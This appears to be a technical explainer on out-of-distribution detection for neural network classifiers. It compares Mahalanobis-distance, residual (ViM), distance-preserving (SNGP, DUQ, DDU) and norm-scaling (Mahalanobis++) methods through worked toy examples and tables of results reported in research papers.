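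d² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + …

Here yᵢ is the deviation from the class mean along principal component i, and λᵢ is the variance along that component. The principal components are perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance. In a ResNet with 512 features trained on CIFAR-10, the first nine components accounted for about 70% of the variance around the class means.

A simple classifier that used only the nine components with the most variance reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. With components 10 to 512, accuracy dropped to 20.5%. For this test, however, Kamoi and Kobayashi computed the components without first subtracting the class means. They call the choice of nine arbitrary, but it is also the number of independent differences between ten logits.

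For detection the result was the opposite. With SVHN as foreign data, the AUROCs were:

| Distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all components | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis, components 1 to 9 | 0.881 |
| Mahalanobis, components 10 to 512 | 0.941 |
| Mahalanobis to the overall mean, without classes | 0.939 |
| Euclidean to the overall mean | 0.893 |

The components nearly useless for classification were thus sufficient for detection. Leaving out the class labels did not make detection worse, which is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' idea that the score measures how well the input fits its closest class. The first nine components still separated many of the house numbers, so they are also somewhat useful for detection.

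Suppose the example network has a third feature, z₃, with zero weight in both logits, a mean of zero in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.1. An input with features (3, 1, 1) gets the same logits as class mean A, and so the same confidence, 98.2%. Its Euclidean distance from that mean is only 1, which is ordinary for class A, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1/0.1² = 100.

This helps only if images unlike the training data produce unusual values in such features. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the house numbers varied more than CIFAR-10 images, even along components with little variance in the training data. A plausible reason is that training teaches a network to suppress differences between images of the same class, but the differences it learns to suppress between photographs of trucks may not be the ones found between house numbers.

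If the distance and the confidence use different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN to their class-free version of the Mahalanobis distance, tuned the combination on SVHN and tested it on scene photographs. The AUROC rose from 0.881 to 0.969 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but fell from 0.767 to 0.564 for one trained on CIFAR-100, where the original Mahalanobis method scored 0.434, worse than chance. The two scores may well be complementary, but weights tuned on one kind of unfamiliar image can fail on another.

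### Directions that the logits leave out entirely

Some directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. A final layer with K classes and d features, where d is larger than K, has at least d − K such directions. A network with 2,048 features and ImageNet's 1,000 classes has at least 1,048. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers altered images heavily but changed their features only along these directions. The altered images looked like nothing in the training data, but the classifier's confidence stayed high.

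One can measure what share of a feature vector's length lies in directions that affect the logits. On BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this share alone separated ImageNet photographs from textures with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.798 for softmax confidence.

Wang and colleagues obtained even better results with a different split. They shift the features so that the logits no longer need constants, then find the D directions in which the training features are largest on average, which span the principal space. The residual r is the part of an input's shifted feature vector that lies outside this space, and its length ‖r‖ can be used as a score by itself. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), the residual uses information "lost in the projection to the logits".

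The residual contains nothing about how well the input fits any particular class. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) therefore turns it into the logit of an imaginary extra class:

f₀ = c‖r‖

The constant c makes the average of f₀ over training images equal to their average largest logit. The ViM score is the softmax probability of the extra class, and a high value indicates a foreign input. Ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by

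c‖r‖ − log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

which is the scaled residual minus the energy score.

In the example with three features, suppose the principal space is the plane of z₁ and z₂, so the residual is |z₃|. If training images have an average largest logit of 5 and an average residual of 0.1, then c = 50. A typical image with features (3, 1, 0.1) gets an extra logit of 5, about equal to its energy score of 5.02, so its ViM probability is 49.5%. This number is useful only for ranking, since a typical training image does not have an even chance of being foreign. For (3, 1, 1), the extra logit is 50 and the probability is almost 100%.

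Wang and colleagues tested these scores on BiT with four foreign datasets. OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O contain varied photographs outside ImageNet's classes, and iNaturalist contains photographs of species. The table gives the average length of the residual, followed by the AUROC of each score:

| Foreign images | Average residual | Confidence | Energy | Residual alone | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
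| Textures | 8.16 | 0.798 | 0.811 | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.989 |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 0.571 | 0.636 | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.839 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 0.842 | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.831 | 0.915 |
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 0.879 | 0.845 | 0.768 | 0.857 | 0.893 |

The residual works best on textures, which move the features far outside the principal space. Photographs of species move them much less, and distinguishing these photographs from ImageNet's own animals and plants requires the finer class information in the logits. The comparison on ImageNet-O is slightly biased against confidence, because the dataset's creators selected images that fool detectors.

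The residual's advantage over the logits can disappear in other networks. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has only 768 features for 1,000 classes, so its final layer may use every direction. On textures, its energy score reached an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.922 for the residual. But the number of features cannot be the whole explanation, because the residual still did much better than energy on average in DeiT, a transformer with the same number of features. ViT-B/16 had also trained on a much larger set of photographs, and DeiT did not have that extra training.

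ViM also lacks the Mahalanobis distance's guarantee far from the training data. In the three-feature example, suppose z₃ stays at zero along the ray α(2, 1). The residual is then zero while the energy score keeps growing, so the input looks more familiar the farther it moves. On other rays, the residual and the energy score can both grow in proportion to α, in which case ViM flags distant inputs only if the scaled residual grows faster than the largest logit.

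## When do inputs unlike the training data land near a class mean?

In the two-class example network, the input (3, −1000) has features (3, 0), because ReLU turns −1000 into zero. Its logits are 4 and −2, so the network predicts class A with 99.75% confidence. The mean of class A is (3, 1), so the squared distance to it is only 1. The input looks like an ordinary member of class A by both scores, and so does (3, −1000000), because it has the same features.

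A detector that accepts squared distances up to 5.99 accepts every input with a negative x₂ and an x₁ between 0.77 and 5.23. These inputs form a strip that extends downward without limit. All inputs on a vertical line within the strip have the same features, so any score computed from the features is the same for all of them.

Neither logit depends on x₂ in this linear region, so the confidence stays at 99.75% however far x₂ falls. Both distances must grow without limit wherever the confidence tends to 1, but that guarantee does not cover this case. Straight down is one of the directions that "almost every" excludes. In directions close to it, the distances grow slowly. Starting from (3, 0), a path that moves 0.001 to the right for every unit down reaches features (4, 0) after 1,000 units, where the squared distance is 2. The detector first flags the input after about 2,234 units.

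### Feature collapse

Feature collapse happens when a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues introduced the term in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) and explained it with an example much like (3, −1000). The coordinates x₁ and x₂ each follow a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped at random. The best possible classifier doesn't use x₂, so a network trained on these labels can discard it without losing accuracy. The network may then give (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0).

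The labels don't determine whether a detector should flag (1, 1000). A value of 1,000 is alarming if x₂ is a medical measurement, but the network is right to ignore x₂ if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet. Classification loss depends only on the probabilities the network gives to training examples, so the network can discard a difference that never affects a label without increasing the loss.

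Some training objectives go further and reward collapse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied networks whose final layer is a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain as an input's features move away from those of the training data. Its training loss contains the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix of similarities between training examples. For two examples with similarity k, and ignoring noise, the determinant is

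1 × 1 − k × k = 1 − k²

One term in the loss shrinks to zero as the two feature vectors become identical, so training can lower the loss by pushing features together. In a two-dimensional test with two classes, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a point from an unrelated area ended up in the same place as one of the classes. A softmax classifier has no such term, so for ordinary classifiers the argument is only that training permits this collapse.

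People can also deliberately alter foreign inputs so that their features look familiar.

### Cats and dogs with the same features

Li and colleagues produced a partial collapse with real photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached 95% accuracy. With dogs as the foreign images, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

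A plausible reason is that dogs share whatever separates cats from vehicles, such as fur or a face. When Li and colleagues plotted the two principal components with the most variance, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats. The Mahalanobis distance failed in this experiment, but the features might still contain some information that distinguishes cats from dogs, because the plot leaves out the other components and the AUROC measures only one way of using the features.

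Networks with many more classes have a similar problem. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave photographs of unfamiliar species features close to those of its training images, while the features of textures were farther away. Nearest-neighbour distance therefore did worse on the species. This was partly because a few extreme training examples had features closer to those of the unfamiliar species than to those of most in-distribution images. Limiting extreme values in the stored training features lowered the FPR95 on species by 5.65 percentage points. This changes what the detector compares an input with, but it can't restore information that the network has discarded.

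### Is the remaining error irreducible?

Li and colleagues estimated how much information the features contain by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from foreign images using labelled examples of both, which a real detector does not have. They tested it on held-out images for four ImageNet-trained networks and three foreign datasets. The oracle still could not clearly separate the harder datasets from ImageNet.

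The oracle's error, defined as 1 minus the AUROC, fell slowly as networks got larger. Even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest of twelve models tested on ImageNet-OOD, the error was more than 5%. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible and conclude that no feature-based method could avoid it.

That conclusion holds only if a linear classifier is the best possible detector. Suppose a single feature equals −1 for one training class, 1 for the other and 0 for every foreign input. A linear classifier can only rank inputs by increasing or decreasing feature value, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the oracle would give an irreducible error of 50%. But the distance to the nearest class mean is 0 for familiar inputs and 1 for foreign ones, which gives an AUROC of 1.

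Some function of the features does at least as well as the oracle, up to sampling error. The best possible ranking uses the ratio of the densities of familiar and foreign features at z, which need not be linear in z, so the unavoidable error for the largest model could be below 5%. The oracle is still a reasonable estimate of the best possible performance, because a linear classifier is much more powerful with hundreds of features than with one, and on ImageNet-OOD the best of six practical scores always fell short of the oracle.

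An error is irreducible only to the extent that familiar and foreign inputs have the same feature distribution. If the distributions are identical, every score computed from those features has an AUROC of 0.5. This limit applies to one layer of one network, and a network trained differently may keep the information that distinguishes the inputs.

### Choosing the right features

A distance can also fail when the features do contain the difference between familiar and foreign inputs, because it also adds up many features that are irrelevant to that difference. Li and colleagues measured this effect by computing principal components from the features of familiar and foreign inputs together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. Keeping only these components raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across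 the four ImageNet networks. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

Choosing the components requires a sample of the images unlike the training data, and the best choice differs between datasets. For the small transformer ViT-S/16, the 32 components selected with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images but made detection of textures and species photographs much worse.

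Li and colleagues also moved the covariance matrix for a ResNet-50 step by step towards the identity matrix. This made the Gaussian model fit the familiar features less well, yet detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. For this dataset, the low-variance directions that the Mahalanobis distance emphasizes apparently added more noise than information. Kamoi and Kobayashi, however, had found that the low-variance components detected house numbers well.

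### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tried to remove the irrelevant features without seeing foreign images. Let dₖ² be the squared Mahalanobis distance to class mean μₖ, and let μ₀ and Σ₀ be the mean and covariance of all training features, ignoring their classes. The relative distance subtracts a second distance from the first:

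rₖ = dₖ² − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

The score is −minₖ rₖ. Apart from constants, rₖ compares the density of class k with the density of the training data as a whole. An input therefore looks familiar if it fits some class better than it fits the training data as a whole.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation in 1,024 dimensions. In the first dimension, the two training classes have means of −1 and 1, the foreign inputs have means of −3 and 3, and the standard deviation is 0.25. Familiar and foreign inputs have the same distribution in all other dimensions.

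A foreign input lies about 2 units, or 8 standard deviations, from the nearest class mean along one dimension, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. The other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of 45, which is large enough to hide much of the difference. The expected AUROC is therefore about 0.83, and the simulation gave 0.831.

In the shared dimensions, the class distribution and the overall distribution are nearly identical, so the subtraction cancels them. What remains in the first dimension averages about 0 for familiar inputs and about 56 for foreign ones. The relative distance separated them perfectly. (A linear oracle would score only 0.5 here, because the foreign inputs lie on both sides of the familiar ones.)

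Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 when they used CIFAR-10 as the foreign data. The CIFAR-10 images were farther away than CIFAR-100 images along the 120 components with the most variance, but about equally far along the rest. The table gives AUROCs for this and other near-OOD tests. The genomics task is to assign short DNA sequences to known bacteria, and CLINC contains requests to a chatbot.

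| Network | Training data | Foreign data | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.801 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| Convolutional network | Known bacteria | Other bacteria | 0.665 | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Known bacteria | Other bacteria | 0.720 | 0.559 | 0.720 |
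| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.923 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | Out-of-scope requests | 0.970 | 0.979 | 0.976 |

In the first four rows, the relative distance does better than the plain distance, but most of the gain only closes the gap between the plain distance and softmax confidence. In the last two rows, the plain distance is slightly better. Before fine-tuning, the relative distance had a large advantage in both of those networks, for example 0.920 against 0.755 on CLINC. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish the classes, which leaves less for the relative distance to cancel.

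### What the subtraction throws away

The overall covariance Σ₀ is the sum of the shared covariance Σ and the covariance of the class means. The means of K classes vary in at most K − 1 directions. The other directions cancel in the relative distance rₖ, so it depends on the features only through at most K − 1 weighted sums. If the final layer has the weights Σ⁻¹μₖ from the Gaussian derivation, the differences between the logits determine those sums, and the relative distance is a logit-based score even though its formula looks like a distance.

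The example network has those weights. Features (52, 50) have a squared distance of 4,802 from class mean A, but their relative distance is −0.67, the same as that of class mean A. The subtraction therefore removes the guarantee of detecting inputs whose features move far away in a direction shared by both classes. The input (3, −1000) has features (3, 0), whose relative distance is −1, so by this measure they are even more familiar than class mean A.

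Trained networks need not have these weights, so their relative distances can still contain information that the logits lack. But for fine-tuned BERT on bacteria, confidence and relative distance have almost the same AUROC, which is consistent with the relative distances adding little. Li and colleagues later found that relative distance did better than plain distance for ResNets, but about the same or worse for vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD. In every case, the Mahalanobis distance with components chosen using the foreign images did better.

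Other scores are designed to use more of the information in the same features. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the distances to all class means, because a familiar image tends to be much closer to one mean than to the others. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance and reports better near-OOD detection with both the plain and the relative distance. Such changes can help when the features contain useful information that the original score gives too little weight. They cannot separate (3, −1000) from (3, 0), because each class mean is equally far from both.

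### Training that preserves distances

If the network discards the information, a fix has to change how the network computes its features. In their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues aimed to enforce their two-sided bound, which requires the distance between two inputs' features to be at least L₁ and at most L₂ times the distance between the inputs.

Their method relies on residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input, so that h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose g never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor c, where c is below 1. Then g can cancel at most a share c of the original distance:

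(1 − c) ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x₁ − x₂‖

If each feature in the example is xᵢ + 0.5 max(0, xᵢ) instead of max(0, xᵢ), the input (3, −1000) has features (4.5, −1000) and the input (3, 1) has features (4.5, 1.5). These features are 1,001.5 units apart, so any sensible distance threshold flags (3, −1000).

Liu and colleagues use spectral normalization to keep g within its limit. At each training step, they estimate the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. If this factor exceeds c, they scale the matrix down so that the factor equals c. For example, if the factor is 4 and c is 0.9, they multiply the matrix by 0.225. ReLU does not increase distances, so the full layer stays within the limit.

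The lower bound weakens with depth because the factors multiply. With ten blocks and c = 0.5, it guarantees only that two inputs stay at least about 0.001 of their original distance apart. With c = 0.9, the fraction falls to one ten-billionth, and if c is above 1, as the method allows, there is no guarantee at all. Batch normalization is also a problem because it can stretch distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured stretching factors of up to about 12 in the batch normalization layers of trained ResNets, so their 2021 method limits these layers too.

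A continuous network that reduces the dimension of its input space must give some different inputs identical features, so L₁ cannot be positive across the whole space. For example, a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and a common Wide ResNet reduces them to 640 features. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can roughly preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimension. That is possible for a limited set of inputs, such as natural photographs if they fill only a small part of pixel space, but an input unlike the training data may not belong to that set.

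### SNGP, DUQ and DDU

Preserving distances in the features is not enough if the final layer does not use them. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) of Liu and colleagues therefore replaces the final linear layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The similarity between two feature vectors is exp(−‖z₁ − z₂‖²/2), which decreases with distance.

Liu and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over ten training runs. This is another measure of detection, and a perfect score is 1. The first dataset in each heading is the training data and the second is foreign.

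| Method | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |
| DUQ | 0.973 | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.732 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |

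For networks trained on CIFAR-100, neither change helped by itself, but the combination did. This is expected from the argument, since a distance-aware final layer and features that preserve distances each need the other. With CIFAR-10, each change alone brought much of the gain. The comparison may favour SNGP somewhat, because Liu and colleagues chose an uncertainty score they had found worked better for distance-aware models.

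SNGP also has a weakness similar to that of a Bayesian last layer. It approximates the Gaussian process with a fixed number of random functions, so adding training data can make the model certain even in regions that contain none of it. In a one-dimensional test by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP's uncertainty in an empty region was wide after 1,000 training points and very narrow after a million. Their method, DUE, uses a different approximation, and its uncertainty stayed wide.

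SV-DKL, an earlier way of training a Gaussian process on features, had an AUROC of 0.498 for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers without the distance constraint and 0.959 with it. A second method, GPDNN, improved from 0.876 to 0.958. But the constrained versions used a Wide ResNet and the unconstrained versions used a VGG-19, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the 2020 method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, learns a centre for each class and measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest one. During training it adds the penalty

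λ (‖∇ₓ Σₖ Kₖ(x)‖² − 1)²

where Kₖ(x) is the similarity between the input and the centre of class k, λ is the weight of the penalty, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. The penalty discourages gradients much larger than 1, which would make the output jump after a tiny change, and gradients near 0, which would make it ignore changes altogether. In a two-dimensional test, a penalty on large gradients alone gave much worse results.

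Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for this speculative, because a gradient describes only one direction at each point. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it would satisfy such a penalty perfectly, yet it gives (3, 1) and (3, −1000) the same value.

DUQ has been hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not produce a usable ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until spectral normalization replaced the gradient penalty.

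Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps the ordinary softmax. As *probly* (2026) describes it, DDU trains a residual network with spectral normalization and then fits one Gaussian per class to the features. A low density under these Gaussians suggests that the input is unlike the training data, while the spread of the softmax probabilities measures uncertainty about the label. Separating the two partly answers the objection that softmax confuses them, provided the features have not collapsed.

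### Does preserving distances solve the problem?

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, confirmed that methods of this kind often detect data unlike the training set well, but found them much weaker at indicating when a prediction is wrong. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, applied corruptions such as noise and blur to the test images, and measured how well each uncertainty score separated correct from incorrect predictions. The AUROC was 0.850 for an ensemble, 0.833 for SNGP, 0.782 for the spread of an ordinary softmax and 0.673 for DDU's feature density. On simulated driving scenes with changing light and weather, DDU fell to 0.467, which is below chance.

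This is a serious problem for using feature density as a general warning that a prediction may be wrong. It is less relevant to OOD detection, because a corrupted photograph of a truck can have unusual features and still get the right label.

Postels and colleagues also varied how strongly the methods were constrained to preserve distances, and found no strong relationship between the strength of the constraint and either OOD detection or the ability to identify errors. This second finding is harder to reconcile with the theory, because if these methods work by preserving distances, a stronger constraint should help. On rotated digits, only MIR, which trains the network so that its input can be reconstructed from its features, clearly got better at identifying errors as the constraint became stronger.

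They suspect the problem is that spectral normalization preserves ordinary distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of how much two photographs differ in content. A photograph of a cat on a sofa can differ less in its pixels from one of a dog on the same sofa than from one of another cat against a different background. A network that preserved pixel distances perfectly would then place the first cat closer to the dog than to the other cat.

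## Why do inputs with small features look familiar?

A completely black photograph, such as one from a covered camera, contains nothing that a classifier has learned to recognize. In many networks its features are small, meaning that the feature vector has a small norm, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance often accepts it as familiar. Other scores computed from the same features reject the photograph easily, so feature collapse is not the cause.

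### Black, white and grey images

For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein assembled 17 sets of simple synthetic images that any good detector should reject. They call the sets unit tests, after the checks programmers run on individual parts of a program. Each set contains 400 images, and a detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%. They count failures instead of averaging the results because accepting 20% of single-colour images would be a serious fault that an average could hide.

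The table gives FPR95 on four of the tests. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, ViT is a vision transformer, and "pretrained" means first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset that contains ImageNet-1K.

| Network | Score | Black | White | Grey | Single colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
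| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| ViT, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT, pretrained | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% |

Most values are close to 0% or 100%, probably because the images within a test are so alike. The 400 black images, for instance, differ only in size and file format.

Softmax confidence rejected every image in these four tests on all three networks. So did a cosine score, which uses only the angle between the features and one vector per class. Confidence did fail another test on the ConvNeXt without pretraining, where it accepted 60.5% of the images. Across 26 networks, the Mahalanobis score, its relative version and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 networks, while the cosine score did so on 7.

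In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace many of these failures to small features. An image with little variation in colour often produces weak activations. For example, a filter with weights (−1, 0, 1) responds to edges, so on three pixels with the same value c it gives −c + 0 + c = 0. This explanation is incomplete for networks with layer normalization, which can enlarge weak activations. But in most of the networks Müller and Hein examined, noise and other simple synthetic images had fairly small feature norms, which supports the explanation.

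Small features also explain why softmax confidence does well on these images. They leave the logits close to the final layer's constants, which usually don't favour any class strongly, so confidence is low.

### A narrow class and a wide class

An example with one feature shows how a small value can look familiar to the Mahalanobis score. Suppose class S has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, class L has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and both classes are equally common. The shared variance is then

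(0.5² + 3²)/2 = 4.625

This is far too large for S and too small for L. Compare a foreign input whose feature is 0 with a genuine member of L whose feature is 16:

| Input | Nearest mean | Squared distance, shared variance | Squared distance, the class's own variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, at 0 | 2 | 0.86 | 16 |
| Member of L, at 16 | 10 | 7.8 | 4 |

The foreign input looks much more familiar than the member of L when distances are measured with the shared variance. If both classes are Gaussian, a detector that accepts 95% of their inputs has to accept squared distances up to about 3.4. It therefore accepts the foreign input and rejects the member of L, and nearly all the familiar inputs it rejects belong to L.

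Using a separate variance for each class would solve the problem here, but it is difficult with real networks. For 1,024 features, a covariance matrix has about 525,000 different entries, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class from which to estimate them. Müller and Hein note that detectors that fit a separate Gaussian to each class have so far not worked for existing ImageNet networks.

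### Distances that are too small

With many features, a small feature vector can look familiar even if all classes are Gaussian and share one covariance. Each independent direction adds 1 on average to a training image's squared distance from its class mean, as in the simulation by Ren and colleagues, so with 1,024 features a typical squared distance is about 1,024.

Suppose Σ is the identity matrix and a class mean has a length of 25. The zero vector has a squared distance of 25² = 625 from this mean. The class's own members have squared distances of around 1,024, with a standard deviation of 45, so the zero vector looks more familiar than almost all of them.

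Its norm, however, is nothing like theirs. Müller and Hein prove (Lemma 3.1) that the norm of Gaussian features rarely strays far from a fixed value. For a class with mean μ, the squared norm has the average

tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖²

and the variance

Σᵢ (2λᵢ² + 4λᵢμᵢ²)

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances λᵢ along the principal components, and μᵢ is the part of the mean along component i. In the example, the average is 1,024 + 625 = 1,649 and the standard deviation is about 67. Nearly all members of the class therefore have norms between 39 and 42.

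A member of this class thus cannot, in practice, have a norm of 0. The Mahalanobis score misses an input with that norm because it flags distances that are too large but not ones that are too small. The problem is worse when the Gaussian model fits the data badly, as with classes S and L, but even a perfect fit would not always prevent it.

### How real features depart from the model

Müller and Hein tested the Gaussian model on SwinV2-B, a pretrained vision transformer with 1,024 features that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly. They sampled features from the fitted Gaussians and compared their norms with those of the training features. The sampled norms varied little within each class, as the lemma predicts, but the training norms varied far more, both within and between classes.

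They also compared the distribution of the features around their class means with a normal distribution along several directions. The features had heavy tails, meaning that values far from the mean were much more common than the Gaussian model predicts.

To check whether the classes share a covariance, they took the difference between each class's variance and the shared variance as a fraction of the shared variance, squared it, and averaged it over all directions and classes. The result is 0 if all classes have the same covariance. For SwinV2-B it was 0.26, which means that a class's variance typically differs from the shared variance by about half (√0.26 ≈ 0.51). For DeiT3-B, another vision transformer, it was 0.24. The example with S and L is more extreme, at 0.89.

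In SwinV2-B, the feature norm largely determined the score. Images with small feature norms looked familiar and images with large ones looked unfamiliar, whether or not they came from ImageNet. Müller and Hein attribute this to the large differences in average feature norm between classes.

As in the example, the detector rejected familiar images unevenly across classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet test images, the rejected images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. If every image had the same 5% chance of rejection, they would come from roughly 900.

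In a further experiment, Müller and Hein changed only the norm of the features of foreign photographs, multiplying them by a factor α, and left the ImageNet features unchanged. The photographs came from NINCO, a collection of 5,879 images from *In or Out?*, each checked individually to make sure it contained no object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

With the features unchanged (α = 1), the FPR95 was 58.2%. At α = 2, the detector rejected every foreign photograph, and at about α = 0.5 it accepted every one. It still accepted them all at α = 0, where every photograph's feature vector is zero. SwinV2-B must therefore have at least one class mean whose squared Mahalanobis distance from zero is below the detector's threshold, like the mean of length 25 in the example.

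### Scaling features to unit length

The remedy that Müller and Hein propose, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its norm before computing anything else:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

The class means and the shared covariance come from the scaled training features, and a new input's features are scaled the same way. This doesn't require retraining the network.

A second feature makes it possible to apply this to the example. Let S have the mean (2, 0) and L the mean (0, 10), with the same standard deviations as before in both features. The shared variance is still 4.625 in each feature. Scaling makes the spreads of the two classes much more alike. S varies sideways by 0.5 at a distance of 2 from the origin, a ratio of 0.25, and L varies by 3 at a distance of 10, a ratio of 0.3. The sideways variances therefore become about 0.06 and 0.09, instead of 0.25 and 9. The squared distances to the nearest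 class mean change as follows:

| Features | Without scaling | With scaling |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the mean of S | 0 | 0.02 |
| (0, 16), a member of L | 7.8 | 0.07 |
| (0.2, 0.2), foreign | 0.71 | 12.6 |
| (0.2, 0), foreign | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| (2000, 0), foreign | about 863,000 | 0.02 |

The member of L now looks familiar, and the foreign input (0.2, 0.2) looks foreign because its direction lies halfway between the two classes.

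Scaling had similar effects on SwinV2-B. The measure of how much the class variances differ fell from 0.26 to 0.12, the tails became lighter, and the rejected ImageNet images came from 728 classes instead of 634. The norm also had much less influence on the score. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, so it went from worse than softmax confidence (48.2%) to better.

Scaling also improved the unit test results, although not for every network. Müller and Hein highlight three pretrained networks that failed no tests after scaling. Before scaling, ConvNeXtV2-B had failed 5 of the 17 tests, SwinV2-B had failed 10, and a ViT first trained on pairs of images and captions had failed 14. Of the 39 networks in their full list, 4 passed every test without scaling and 19 did with it. Most of the networks that still failed had trained only on ImageNet-1K. Without pretraining,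 ConvNeXt-B went from 16 failures to 15, and DeiT3-B went from 14 to 15. Since scaling removes the direct effect of small norms on the score, they are not the only reason simple images look familiar.

### Networks that gain nothing from scaling

The main exceptions on photographs are vision transformers trained with a recipe called augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and regularization (measures against overfitting). The table gives FPR95 on NINCO for pretrained networks:

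| Network | Without scaling | With scaling |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-L, augreg | 24.2% | 28.9% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 69.8% | 45.9% |

The features of the two augreg networks fit the Gaussian model fairly well even without scaling. Their norms vary little, their tails are lighter than those of the other networks, and the norm does not correlate with the score. In the base-sized network, the measure of differences between class variances is only 0.05, and scaling does not change it. Scaling can therefore improve the fit only slightly, and it removes some information that the score was evidently using.

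Neither the architecture nor the pretraining guarantees this. The augreg2 network started from the same pretrained weights as the ViT-B augreg network, but its final training on ImageNet-1K used a different learning rate and augmentation. It classifies slightly more images correctly (85.1% against 84.5%), but its norms vary widely. Without scaling, its detector accepts more than twice as many foreign photographs. Müller and Hein do not explain why the augreg recipe produces such regular features.

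A ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images apart, is an extreme case in the other direction. Scaling lowered its FPR95 on NINCO from 98.3% to 59.6%. A plausible reason is that this loss typically compares only the directions of vectors, so training does little to keep their lengths consistent.

### Do foreign inputs usually have smaller features?

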